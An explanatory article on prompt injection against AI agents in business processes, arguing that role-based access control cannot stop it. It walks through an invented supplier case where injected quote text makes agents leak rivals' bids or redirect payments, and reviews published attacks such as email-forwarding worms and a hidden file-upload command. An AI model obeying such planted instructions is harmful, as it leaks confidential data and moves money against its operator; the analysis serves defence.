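# Prompt injection and compromised external agents in business workflows: why role-based access control is not enough

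## Business processes run by AI agents, and what an attacker can reach

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which someone places instructions in what the model reads and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or the organisation that runs it. The damage depends on what the model can do. Organisations now let AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, read mail, update records, pay invoices and exchange messages with other firms' agents. Text from an outsider, or an outside agent that an attacker controls, can lead these programs to leak data or move money. Business software has long relied on role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to roles and lets each user or agent do what its roles allow, but these attacks can succeed even when every permission check passes.

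### From workflow engine to agent

The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) defines a business process as a set of linked activities that together achieve a business objective, normally within an organisation that has defined roles. When a company buys machine parts, for example, somebody asks for quotes, somebody compares them and places an order, and somebody else checks the invoice and pays it. Business process management (BPM) means designing, executing and supervising such steps. A process can also span organisations, such as a customer and its supplier.

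A workflow engine is the software that runs the automated part of a business process. It works from a process definition, which sets out a network of activities, the conditions for starting and ending, and the people and applications each activity needs. When a new case arrives, the engine creates an instance of the process, works out which activity comes next, and hands a work item to a person or program with the right role. In what the Workflow Management Coalition called production workflow, designers fix most of the rules in advance. The amount on an invoice may decide which branch the case takes, but only because a designer wrote a rule about amounts, and text added to the invoice cannot create a new branch. The coalition also recognised "ad-hoc" workflow, in which the rules can change while the process runs. An agentic workflow, a business process in which AI agents choose and carry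 out some of the steps, is closer to ad-hoc workflow, except that a model now does much of the choosing.

A language model alone only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the tedious result, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. With tools, the user no longer has to carry out these steps. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database query or a command that sends mail. The model writes the tool's name and the values to use, the program around the model runs the call, and the result goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The context window holds the operator's instructions, the task, and any emails, documents and tool results the agent has collected while working. The model chooses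 its next step based on all of this text.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026), a manifesto by eighteen researchers in BPM and AI, describes a shift from automation to autonomy. Automation executes predefined tasks exactly as specified, while an autonomous agent perceives, reasons and chooses how to act. The systems it describes combine people and software, and at least some of their agents are "process-aware", meaning that they operate in line with the organisation's processes, constraints and goals. A mechanism called framing is meant to ensure this by restricting the agents' autonomy through their knowledge and goals. A frame may prescribe steps or only forbid outcomes. In one example, a rule forbids deleting a rejected student assignment without telling the student, but the agent may decide whether to send the email or update the database first.

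Calvanese and colleagues leave open how to build a frame, and much of the security depends on how it is built. A frame that exists only as instructions to the model is more text in the context window, next to whatever a supplier has sent. They also mention another kind of frame, a central purchasing system that blocks the creation or payment of an order without a second approval. Because that system is outside the model, the wording of an email can't change it.

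Most of what follows concerns two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data sources in a standard format. Its specification includes security principles, such as requiring user consent before the application invokes any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce them, so the application's developers must. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, because a tool typically performs one specific function with well-defined inputs and outputs. An agent that uses A2A publishes a card, a small file that states what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that the protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The client receives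 the card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

Purchasing departments already use agents of this kind. Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP* describes a Procurement Agent, in public preview in 2026, that monitors suppliers' messages and works out how a changed order would affect stock and production. At Farmlands Cooperative, a rural supplier in New Zealand, it reads supplier emails, summarises the changes they request for staff to approve, and drafts follow-ups on late orders. Microsoft says the agent automates half of the cooperative's purchase-order email. According to the product documentation, it sends no mail on its own unless an administrator turns that feature on, and Microsoft advises doing so only after staff have reviewed its drafts over a long period. Microsoft also advises customers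 to control data permissions tightly enough that nobody can manipulate business data to influence the AI.

### The supplier example

The following case is invented, and it removes both of those people.

A manufacturer buys parts from several suppliers and runs the process with three AI agents. The intake agent reads and replies to the suppliers' quotes and messages, and it can see every bid because it has to compare offers. The records agent edits the suppliers' entries in the company's register, including their bank details. The payments agent pays approved invoices of up to 10,000 euros without human involvement. Each agent has a role with the permissions its job requires. At most suppliers, people write the emails, but one supplier has its own AI agent, which deals with the intake agent directly. This is an external agent, meaning that another party runs it and the manufacturer sees only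 its messages.

In attack A, a supplier tries to learn its rivals' bids by putting text into its quote that leads the intake agent to include them in its reply. The agent is permitted to read the bids because it compares them, and to write to this supplier because it answers quotes. The reply leaves through the usual channel and looks like ordinary correspondence. The failure is that the agent followed instructions in a bidder's text as though the manufacturer had written them.

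In attack B, an attacker tries to steal money that the manufacturer owes to an existing supplier. The attacker's message leads the intake agent to pass a change of bank account to the records agent. Because the request comes from inside the workflow, the records agent accepts it and replaces the supplier's account with the attacker's. Some weeks later, the real supplier sends an invoice for less than 10,000 euros, the manufacturer approves it, and the payments agent pays the attacker. All three agents misplace their trust, since the intake agent relies on a stranger's message, the records agent relies on the intake agent, and the payments agent relies on the register.

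Attack B uses an old fraud against an AI agent. For years, criminals have posed as suppliers by email to get payments redirected, but until recently they had to deceive an employee. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. That total also includes other email frauds.

The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an outsider can put something in, get something out or cause an effect. In the supplier example, the ways in include the text of a quote, its attachments, messages from the supplier's agent, and any web page or shared file that an agent consults and an outsider could have edited. The ways out include ordinary replies and bank transfers. An older purchasing system without agents also receives quotes, but a quote can do harm there only by exploiting a fault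 in the code that processes it or fooling the person who reads it. When an agent reads the quote, an attacker can also use its wording to manipulate the agent.

The attack surface also extends inside the workflow. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) counts shared memory as a direct attack surface alongside external interfaces, because untrusted text in stored notes can change what an agent does. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) constructs a case in which two agents prepare a quarterly financial report, one coordinating the work and the other fetching data. Their control flow comes from a plan that the AI makes at run time instead of from compiled code. The attacker plants instructions in an external tax database and never contacts either agent. The pipeline reads the database, and the instructions end up in the finished report,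 which gets past both the automated filters and the human check. Attack B can reach the payments agent in the supplier example in a similar way, even if that agent never reads a supplier's email, because it reads the result of the email from the register.

Exfiltration is the movement of confidential data to someone not entitled to it. Attack A is exfiltration because the recipient was not entitled to the data, even though nobody broke into anything and the data left by a route the manufacturer uses every day. An agent may have permission to read a bid and to write to a supplier without having permission to tell the supplier about the bid. *GreyZone* (2026) offers a close parallel, in which a collaboration agent may read private information to help an authorised user but must not disclose it to another participant.

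An unauthorised action is one that nobody with the authority to order it intended, even if the system permitted it. An access log does not record what those people intended. After attack B, the log shows a records agent editing a record and a payments agent paying an approved invoice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "workflow integrity loss" for a broader problem, in which an agent with write access makes changes that are each within its authority but together turn the authorised process into a different one. In attack B, the manufacturer had authorised payments to its suppliers, but the payment went to a thief. An action can also be unauthorised without an attacker, as when an agent misreads a genuine letter and overwrites the wrong account. The reply in attack A is an unauthorised action too, and the term "exfiltration"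 specifies what happened to the data.

### The problem as practitioners and researchers put it

People who manage business processes had similar worries before they had agents. For *Agentic Business Process Management*, a study that shares its main title with the manifesto, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 BPM practitioners about what they expected from agents. The interviewees hoped for efficiency and better data, but feared cybersecurity threats, unauthorised decisions, over-reliance that would weaken human judgement, bias, opaque decisions and lost jobs. They would let an agent prepare data unsupervised, but wanted its autonomy restricted in high-risk areas such as system changes and external communications. Attack A does its harm through an external communication, and attack B through a system change. One interviewee opposed autonomous changes to source systems because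 different teams manage those systems and have to coordinate.

This is good evidence of what experienced people would want to withhold, but not of what agents do. Ten of the 22 participants knew the term "agentic AI", and none had practical experience with it. Most came from multinational companies, so smaller firms are barely represented.

The manifesto discusses this problem under challenge C2, on security and privacy. Calvanese and colleagues want agents to have "conversational actionability", the ability to turn a conversation into a decision or an action. They warn that agents with this ability may take in malicious prompts or deal with compromised external agents (outside agents that now serve an attacker), which may lead to data exfiltration or unauthorised actions. They add that an attacker might poison the memory of an agent that learns from experience, and that an agent's explanations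 of its reasoning might leak business secrets. They consider hidden instructions in the documents an agent processes to be an open problem, and say that guardrails rigid enough to stop every attack would also stop the agent from adapting, which is the reason for using an agent.

Their own running example shows how easy the problem is to overlook. It is also a supplier process, in which a buyer's agent requests quotes and suppliers' agents bid. In the example, the suppliers' agents are part of the system and continuously align their goals with those of the procurement process. A real buyer has few ways to check whether another company's agent does this, especially when it can see only the agent's card and the state of a task.

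The manifesto also states in C2 that agentic systems require "novel security models (mainly based on role-based access control)". The parenthesis could describe today's models, in which case the new ones must go beyond RBAC, or it could describe the new models, in which case RBAC is their foundation. The second reading is more natural grammatically, but the rest of the passage suggests the first, because the defences it lists are mostly of other kinds: gateways that filter inputs and outputs, designs that confine an agent to predefined calls, and process mining, the analysis of event logs, used to monitor for suspicious deviations in real time. If the new models are meant to rest mainly on roles, attacks A and B are an immediate problem for them, because every agent in both attacks stays within its role throughout.

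## What role-based access control guarantees in a business process

Staying within a role has an exact meaning, narrower than the everyday one. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined it with a few sets and relations. In 2000, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn combined this model with their own earlier one, on which IBM, Siemens and others had based products since 1994. The combined model became an American national standard in 2004, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

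### Users, roles and the access decision

The base model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A role is a job function together with the authority and responsibility that go with it. A permission is an approval to carry out some operation on some object, such as reading a file or crediting an account. A session is a stretch of work during which one user switches on some or all of the roles he or she holds. Two relations tie these sets together:

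- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment, lists which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment, lists which roles carry which permissions.

The assignments of users to roles (UA) and of permissions to roles (PA) are both many-to-many. Each session s belongs to a single user throughout, and its active roles, roles(s), must be among those that UA gives that user. Within the session, the user has every permission that PA assigns to at least one active role.

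Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, split a permission into an operation and an object, and wrote the access decision as a function:

CheckAccess(s, op, ob) is true if and only if there is a role r in roles(s) such that ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA.

So the answer depends on who is asking, in which active roles, for which operation on which object. Nothing else enters into it.

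Roles can also form a hierarchy, a partial order in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In one of the 1996 examples, a physician can do everything a health-care provider can, and a primary-care physician can do everything a physician can. With a hierarchy, the check counts inherited permissions as well as direct ones.

Much of RBAC's appeal is that it simplifies administration. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator replaces one entry in the user assignment (UA) instead of removing the old permissions one by one. An organisation can also give each role only the permissions its work requires, a principle called least privilege. RBAC makes this easier but does not enforce it, so a careless security officer can still give a role far more permissions than it needs.

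Both papers define a user as a human being. Sandhu and colleagues mention that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but they set this aside for simplicity, and Ferraiolo and colleagues did the same five years later. The mathematics works equally well if the members of U are AI agents. In the supplier example, the two relations might look like this:

| User | Role (from UA) | Permissions of the role (from PA) |
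|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Bid handler | Read suppliers' messages; read all bids; send replies to suppliers; send requests to the records agent |
| Records agent | Register editor | Read and update suppliers' entries, including bank details |
| Payments agent | Payer | Read the register; pay approved invoices of up to 10,000 euros |

Under these assignments, if a supplier's message causes the intake agent to try to change a bank account itself, CheckAccess returns false because none of that agent's roles has permission to update the register. The payments agent cannot change the account it pays into or pay an invoice for 12,000 euros. These limits hold whatever the model has read, because the check runs outside the model.

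Attack A needs two operations from the intake agent, reading the bids and sending a reply to a supplier. CheckAccess returns true for both, and it doesn't take the text of the reply as an input. In attack B, it returns true when the records agent tries to update the supplier's bank details, again without taking the new account number as an input. The formalism allows an administrator to define a finer permission, such as sending only replies that contain no rival's bid, because Sandhu and colleagues treat permissions as "uninterpreted symbols". But somebody would still have to write the program that recognises a rival's bid in prose, and RBAC doesn't help with that.

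### Splitting a transaction between several people

Access checks do little against an employee who legitimately holds every permission that a fraud requires. Long before computers, businesses dealt with this by separating duties, which means assigning the steps of a sensitive transaction to different parties. David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), used purchasing as their example. Its four steps are authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. An employee who did all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive, so each step goes to a different employee. The records should then match what happened in the warehouse unless some of the four conspire.

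RBAC can express a version of this rule. The proposed standard defines static separation of duty as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. For example, an organisation might bar anyone from holding three of the four roles in its purchasing function. The manufacturer in the supplier example could adopt the pair ({register editor, payer}, 2), which its three agents already satisfy, so that no user can both change an account and pay into it.

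In a role hierarchy, the manufacturer could create a finance manager role senior to both of these roles. Whoever held it would inherit both sets of permissions without being directly assigned either junior role. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to allow this. Ferraiolo and colleagues ruled it out by counting inherited membership when they apply the constraint.

Dynamic separation of duty is more lenient because it lets a user hold conflicting roles and only forbids activating n or more of them together. For example, a shop employee may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before approving corrections to the drawer as supervisor. Ferraiolo and colleagues' formula applies this limit to each session separately, although their prose speaks of roles active "within or across" a user's sessions. Under the formula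 alone, a user with two sessions open could be a cashier in one and a supervisor in the other. This gap matters more for software that opens many sessions in parallel than for a person at a till.

### Rules for a particular case

RBAC does not control the order of steps in a process. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase requisition, which has to pass through several stages before it leads to an order. They consider control of that sequence outside the scope of RBAC and suggest that other controls could be added on top of RBAC.

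Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999) built such a layer in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*. Their running example is a tax refund. A clerk prepares a cheque, two different managers each approve or reject it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a clerk then issues or voids the cheque. The clerk who prepared the cheque must not be the one who issues it. Exclusive roles cannot capture this rule well, because both tasks belong to the role of clerk. The office could split that role into preparers and issuers, but then no clerk could prepare one cheque and issue another, even though the rule allows this. To enforce the rule, the system must track who performed each task for each cheque.

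Bertino and colleagues call this dynamic separation of duties too, though they mean something different from a limit on the roles active in a session. They sort constraints by when a system can evaluate them:

- A static constraint, such as a minimum number of roles in the workflow, can be checked before anything runs.
- A dynamic constraint depends entirely on what happens during the run. For example, a user whose attempts at a task have failed more than four times may not try again.
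- A hybrid constraint allows a partial check in advance. If two different managers must approve the cheque and the office has only one, the workflow is bound to fail. If it has several, the system still has to watch who approves.

Their system stores the constraints as clauses in a logic program and checks whether they are consistent. Before the workflow starts, a planner works out which users and roles could perform each task, and it revises the plan if something changes, such as a task aborting. The planner relies on a specification that lists the tasks in a fixed order and estimates how many times each will run.

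Constraints like these can make a process impossible to complete. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) formalizes this with a set of steps S, a set of users U, a relation A ⊆ S × U that records who may perform which step, and a set of constraints C. A plan is a function π: S → U that assigns each step to a user. The constraint (s, s′, ≠) requires π(s) ≠ π(s′), which is separation of duties, and (s, s′, =) requires the same user for both. The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether any plan satisfies both A and C.

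Suppose the manufacturer requires three different employees to handle each change of bank account. One proposes the change, another confirms it, and a third releases the first payment to the new account. Anna and Ben may propose, Ben and Carla may confirm, and only Ben may release payments. The process can finish only if Anna proposes, Carla confirms and Ben pays. If Carla leaves the company, only Ben can confirm or pay, and he may not do both, so nobody can finish the process, although each rule looks sensible by itself. Even while Carla is there, if Ben uses his permission to propose a change, nobody else may release the payment.

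*On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) gives two uses for an algorithm that solves this problem. A designer can test a workflow before putting it into service, and a reference monitor, the component that decides each request as it arrives, can take the rest of the process into account. Such a monitor would stop Ben from proposing the change. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) recounts a proof by Wang and Li that the problem is NP-hard even when every constraint has the form (s, s′, ≠), so no known algorithm solves all large instances quickly. The proof translates graph colouring into a workflow in which steps are the points of the graph, users are the colours, and each constraint is a line whose two ends need different colours. For separation rules of this kind, though,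 some algorithms have running times that grow steeply only with the number of steps, and most processes have few steps compared with the number of employees.

### Permissions that expire and programs that keep the books valid

In all these schemes, a payer has permission to pay before any payment is due and keeps it after paying. *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) calls such access control passive. If a subject has a permission, the system grants the request, any number of times and regardless of the work in progress. Thomas and Sandhu wanted permissions to be active only while a task needs them.

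Thomas and Sandhu's basic unit is the authorisation-step, which they modelled on a signature on a paper form. Many sales clerks may be entitled to sign sales orders, but one clerk signs order 1208, and that signature enables certain actions and is valid for a limited time. Likewise, an authorisation-step has a set of trustees who could grant it, one trustee who does, and a set of permissions that the grant enables. It starts out dormant, becomes valid when a trustee grants it, can be put on hold, and finally becomes invalid. Each permission has a usage count and disappears when the count runs out. Ordinary access control records triples of subject, object and action, to which Thomas and Sandhu add the usage count and the authorisation-step.

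Under this model, approving an invoice in the supplier example would permit one payment of that invoice, and the payments agent would have no standing permission to pay anything. This limits what an attacker can do with a captured agent. Current proposals for task-scoped authorisation of AI agents revive the idea. In 1997 it was a conceptual design, and Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype. They left policy languages and enforcement to later work.

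Besides separating duties, Clark and Wilson required well-formed transactions, meaning that users may change important records only through programs that keep those records valid. They call the protected records constrained data items and the programs transformation procedures. The model is double-entry bookkeeping, where a payment out of the cash account needs a matching entry elsewhere, so a clerk who alters only one side leaves the books out of balance. Someone has to certify that each procedure takes the records from one valid state to another. The system then keeps a list of which procedures each user may run on which records, and refuses everything else. This is stricter than a general permission to update the register, because the user may update it only through the listed procedures.

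One of their rules covers input from outside, which they call unconstrained data. A certified procedure that accepts such data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it, for every possible value. A programmer can meet that standard for the format of an account number entered in a web form. Meeting it for an agent that reads letters would require certifying how a language model responds to every possible letter.

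### The guarantee and its assumptions

If administrators have set up the roles, constraints and procedures correctly and no operation bypasses the check, these controls together guarantee that every operation in the process comes from an authenticated user whose role permits it at that point. They also guarantee that no single user can complete a set of steps that the rules divide among several.

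The two conditions at the start of that sentence are already hard to meet. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that no operation bypass the check, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single action by an agent may trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services. The guarantee is still worth having. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control framework for agents, draws a comparison with ordinary computing, where access control alone does not stop phishing or buffer overflows but every secure system needs it.

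This guarantee keeps the company's money and secrets safe only if four further assumptions hold. These assumptions are not explicit in the formal models, and they were mostly reasonable for human staff and conventional programs.

1. *A request expresses the decision of the role's holder.* CheckAccess establishes which session a request comes from, and the organisation infers that the user wanted the operation. In the 1996 model, users decide for themselves which roles to activate, and Thomas and Sandhu note that whoever grants an authorisation on paper usually takes responsibility for what follows. Fraudsters could always deceive an employee, but the employee was at least supposed to judge whether a request made sense.

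2. *Data passing through a step does not choose the next step.* In a conventional workflow, data can select only among branches that a designer has provided. The planner of Bertino and colleagues depends on this, since it assigns people to tasks that it knows in advance.

3. *Two roles mean two independent judgements.* Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving separate tasks to people with different skills or "divergent interests", so that fraud requires collusion. Sandhu and colleagues add that separation breaks down if one person has two user identifiers, and they therefore demand exactly one identifier per human being. A company that runs short of staff for a separation rule has to hire or retrain somebody. With AI agents it can create another account, which satisfies π(s) ≠ π(s′) on paper even if both accounts run the same model and read the same message.

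4. *Data leaves only where the process model sends it.* RBAC checks each operation separately and does not follow the contents of a bid from one to the next. Military systems had long used labels that restrict the direction in which information may flow, and Sandhu and colleagues say that roles presume no such policy, though an organisation can enforce both at once. Where only roles are in place, the company relies on its staff and programs to put the right contents into each message.

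Attack A violates the first and last of these assumptions, and attack B the first three, without a single incorrect answer from CheckAccess.

### Process security when a step is not deterministic

Researchers in business process management have begun to notice the gap. In *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes*, Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues (2026) observe that security work in their field has concentrated on infrastructure, such as shared cloud platforms, connected devices and attacks that spread between IT systems, and that it "often assumes deterministic systems". A deterministic system always does the same thing with the same input, so a designer can predict its behaviour. The observation is a passing remark that follows one citation for each kind of infrastructure, so it is an informed impression rather than a count. The fixed task lists of the 1990s models are consistent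 with it. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the static rules of access control suit predictable environments and cannot manage the information that moves between agents.

Engelberg and colleagues also find that existing catalogues of AI threats describe applications and do not let a company work out how a weakness in one agent would affect a whole process. They propose a framework that combines a semantic model with a reasoning mechanism. The model is a structured description of the activities in a process, the security properties each activity needs, the components of an AI agent and the threats to each component. The reasoning mechanism compares the security properties an activity needs with those the agent might violate.

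They demonstrate the idea on recruitment. Receiving applications involves contact with outsiders, so this activity must keep the company's intellectual property confidential. Selecting the top applications needs what they call response integrity, meaning that the selection is correct. The AI agent under consideration contains a language model, and the framework links language models to prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. An applicant could hide instructions in a résumé to obtain a favourable evaluation or extract the hiring criteria. If the company asks whether this agent is suitable for both activities, the framework should warn that the agent may compromise the integrity of the selection if it works alone. The company could then have a person check the results.

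This analysis considers whether the holder of a role can be trusted with the content it will read, which CheckAccess has no way to represent. In the supplier example, it would attach confidentiality to handling bids and integrity to editing the register, and it would flag the intake agent and the records agent before the manufacturer deployed them. The work is preliminary, however. Engelberg and colleagues have not yet formalised or automated the reasoning, and they plan to test its usefulness in interviews with experts. The demonstration also marks each property only as satisfied or potentially violated, so it gives the same warning about an agent that attackers fool half the time and one that they fool once in ten thousand attempts.

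## Prompt injection: what it is and what it is not

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write a taunt instead. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that companies were building products by pasting their customers' text onto a prewritten prompt, so any customer could do what Goodside had done. That same week, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot to post a threat to overthrow the president. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI in May under the name "command injection".

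In all these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can instead leave instructions in a web page or an email for somebody else's assistant to read, which they called indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with access to email and an address book. When it read a message containing their instructions, it forwarded the message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same. They also found that the filter in Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, blocked some instructions when a user typed them, but the same instructions took effect when they came from a web page. These demonstrations, mostly with prepared content, establish that the attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often it works.

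In either form, if the model ignores the planted instructions, the injection was only attempted. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems separates the two forms by the attacker's position. In a direct attack the attacker is the system's main user, and in an indirect one the attacker controls something the system will read. Attack A is indirect, even though the supplier exchanges messages with the intake agent, because the agent works for the manufacturer and the supplier's quote is material for it to process.

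### Why the model follows the wrong text

When a quote arrives in the supplier example, the following happens:

1. The program around the model puts markers around each part of the context window to show its role, such as system, user or tool output.
2. It converts everything, markers included, into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until it has written a reply or a tool call.

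Step 3 does not check whether a token comes from a source authorized to give instructions. The markers are also tokens, and they affect the output only because the model has learned to respond to them.

Model providers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns. Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such training in 2024, with three levels of priority, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Ordinary training data reinforce this, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, because the replies in them almost always comply with the system prompt. Models therefore have a strong tendency to follow the hierarchy, but they can still give too much internal weight to lower-priority text, as *Steering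 Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes. This is much weaker protection than CheckAccess, which refuses a forbidden operation every time, however the request is worded.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identified the source of a text by how it sounded, even when its role marker indicated a different source. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and marked them as tool output. Across four models, the classifier gave a probability of 76 to 88 percent that this text came from the user, and never more than 20 percent that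 it came from a tool.

To test whether this confusion matters, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the next passage came from the user, which affected the model's internal representation much as a real marker would. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file in 2 percent of the cases where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and in 70 percent of those where it rated the command most like user text. These figures show how the attack's success varies with the confusion, but they don't measure the risk to a particular company. The classifier experiments covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the roles more clearly. Still, this is the best available evidence that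 the attacks work because models fail to recognise who is speaking, which explains why a model can resist familiar attacks but not reworded ones.

### Jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean any trick played on a chatbot, which Willison (2024) complained about. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application and requires someone to have combined trusted and untrusted text.

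A supplier who persuaded the intake agent to explain how to make nerve gas would be jailbreaking it. In attack A, the supplier instead wants a table of prices, which the manufacturer's purchasing manager may request every morning. Safety training gives the model no reason to refuse that request, so a model that never produces dangerous content can still leak the bids.

Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking in this way. NIST classes jailbreaking as one kind of direct attack through prompts, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) analyses both as failures of the instruction hierarchy. The mechanisms do overlap, but Willison's distinction is more useful for a business because a supplier's assurance that its model is hard to jailbreak does not cover attack A.

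### SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's name into a command, and a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can delete a table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a blank in it and send the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

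In his first post, Willison hoped for something similar, with one input for instructions and others for data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already had separate inputs, and that injection through the data input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models available then.

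The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Training a model to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that does not make it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders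 can always manipulate into misusing its authority, and he advises organisations to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

NIST, on the other hand, describes "a similar flaw" behind SQL injection and prompt injection, since both exploit a channel shared by data and instructions. The attacks do have that cause in common, and David C's objection is about how to fix it. A security team that takes the analogy too far will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and may believe a vendor who offers one.

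His argument rests on how current models work, so it does not rule out a fix through a different architecture. But any architecture would face another obstacle, because the manufacturer wants a supplier's quote to affect what the intake agent does, whereas a name can be stored in a database column without affecting anything. If the supplier writes that delivery will take six weeks longer, the agent should act differently. In December 2025, OpenAI likewise wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

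### Phishing an employee

OpenAI made that remark while comparing prompt injection to scams. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information, but aimed at an AI. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than Goodside's blunt command. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such email, which posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI adds that filters rarely catch such messages, because recognising them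 is as hard as recognising a lie.

The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with scams misleading, and the two do differ. A clerk knows that a supplier's email comes from a supplier, so a fraudster who wants to give orders has to impersonate someone with authority. But a model may treat text as the user's because a sentence in it says so. An attacker can also hide instructions where a person wouldn't see them, for example in text that is invisible on the page. And a clerk who falls for a trick can warn colleagues, while wording that works on one agent is likely to work on others running the same model.

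The comparison is more useful as design advice. A sensible company limits the refunds its customer-service staff can issue because customers may deceive them, and OpenAI recommends limiting agents in the same way.

### A formal definition

Goodside's example was easy to classify because the two instructions contradicted each other, but business documents are full of legitimate instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) objects to an earlier definition, used in several benchmarks, that counts a prompt in any data input as an attack. Under that definition, an oven temperature in a recipe would count as an attack on a cooking assistant. The paper argues that the same text can be an attack or a legitimate request, depending on who wrote it and what the agent is supposed to be doing.

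In their model, an agent chooses an action aₜ at step t on the basis of the user's prompt, the record of the run so far (Tr) and its memory. They then define:

- I, a function that returns the inputs that acted as instructions for aₜ;
- L, a function that returns the sources of an input x;
- S_auth, the set of sources that are authenticated at that moment;
- H_a(aₜ, Tr, o₀), which is 1 if the action serves the authorised objective o₀ and 0 if it does not.

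Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows an unauthenticated source and takes an action that does not serve its task. Formally, some input x in I has a source s in L(x) with s ∉ S_auth, and H_a(aₜ, Tr, o₀) = 0.

Attack A meets both conditions. The supplier is not an authenticated source of instructions, and telling one bidder what the others offered does not help the manufacturer compare offers. The attack also violates data isolation, Siu and colleagues' term for the separate requirement that information flow only between parties that the system's permissions connect.

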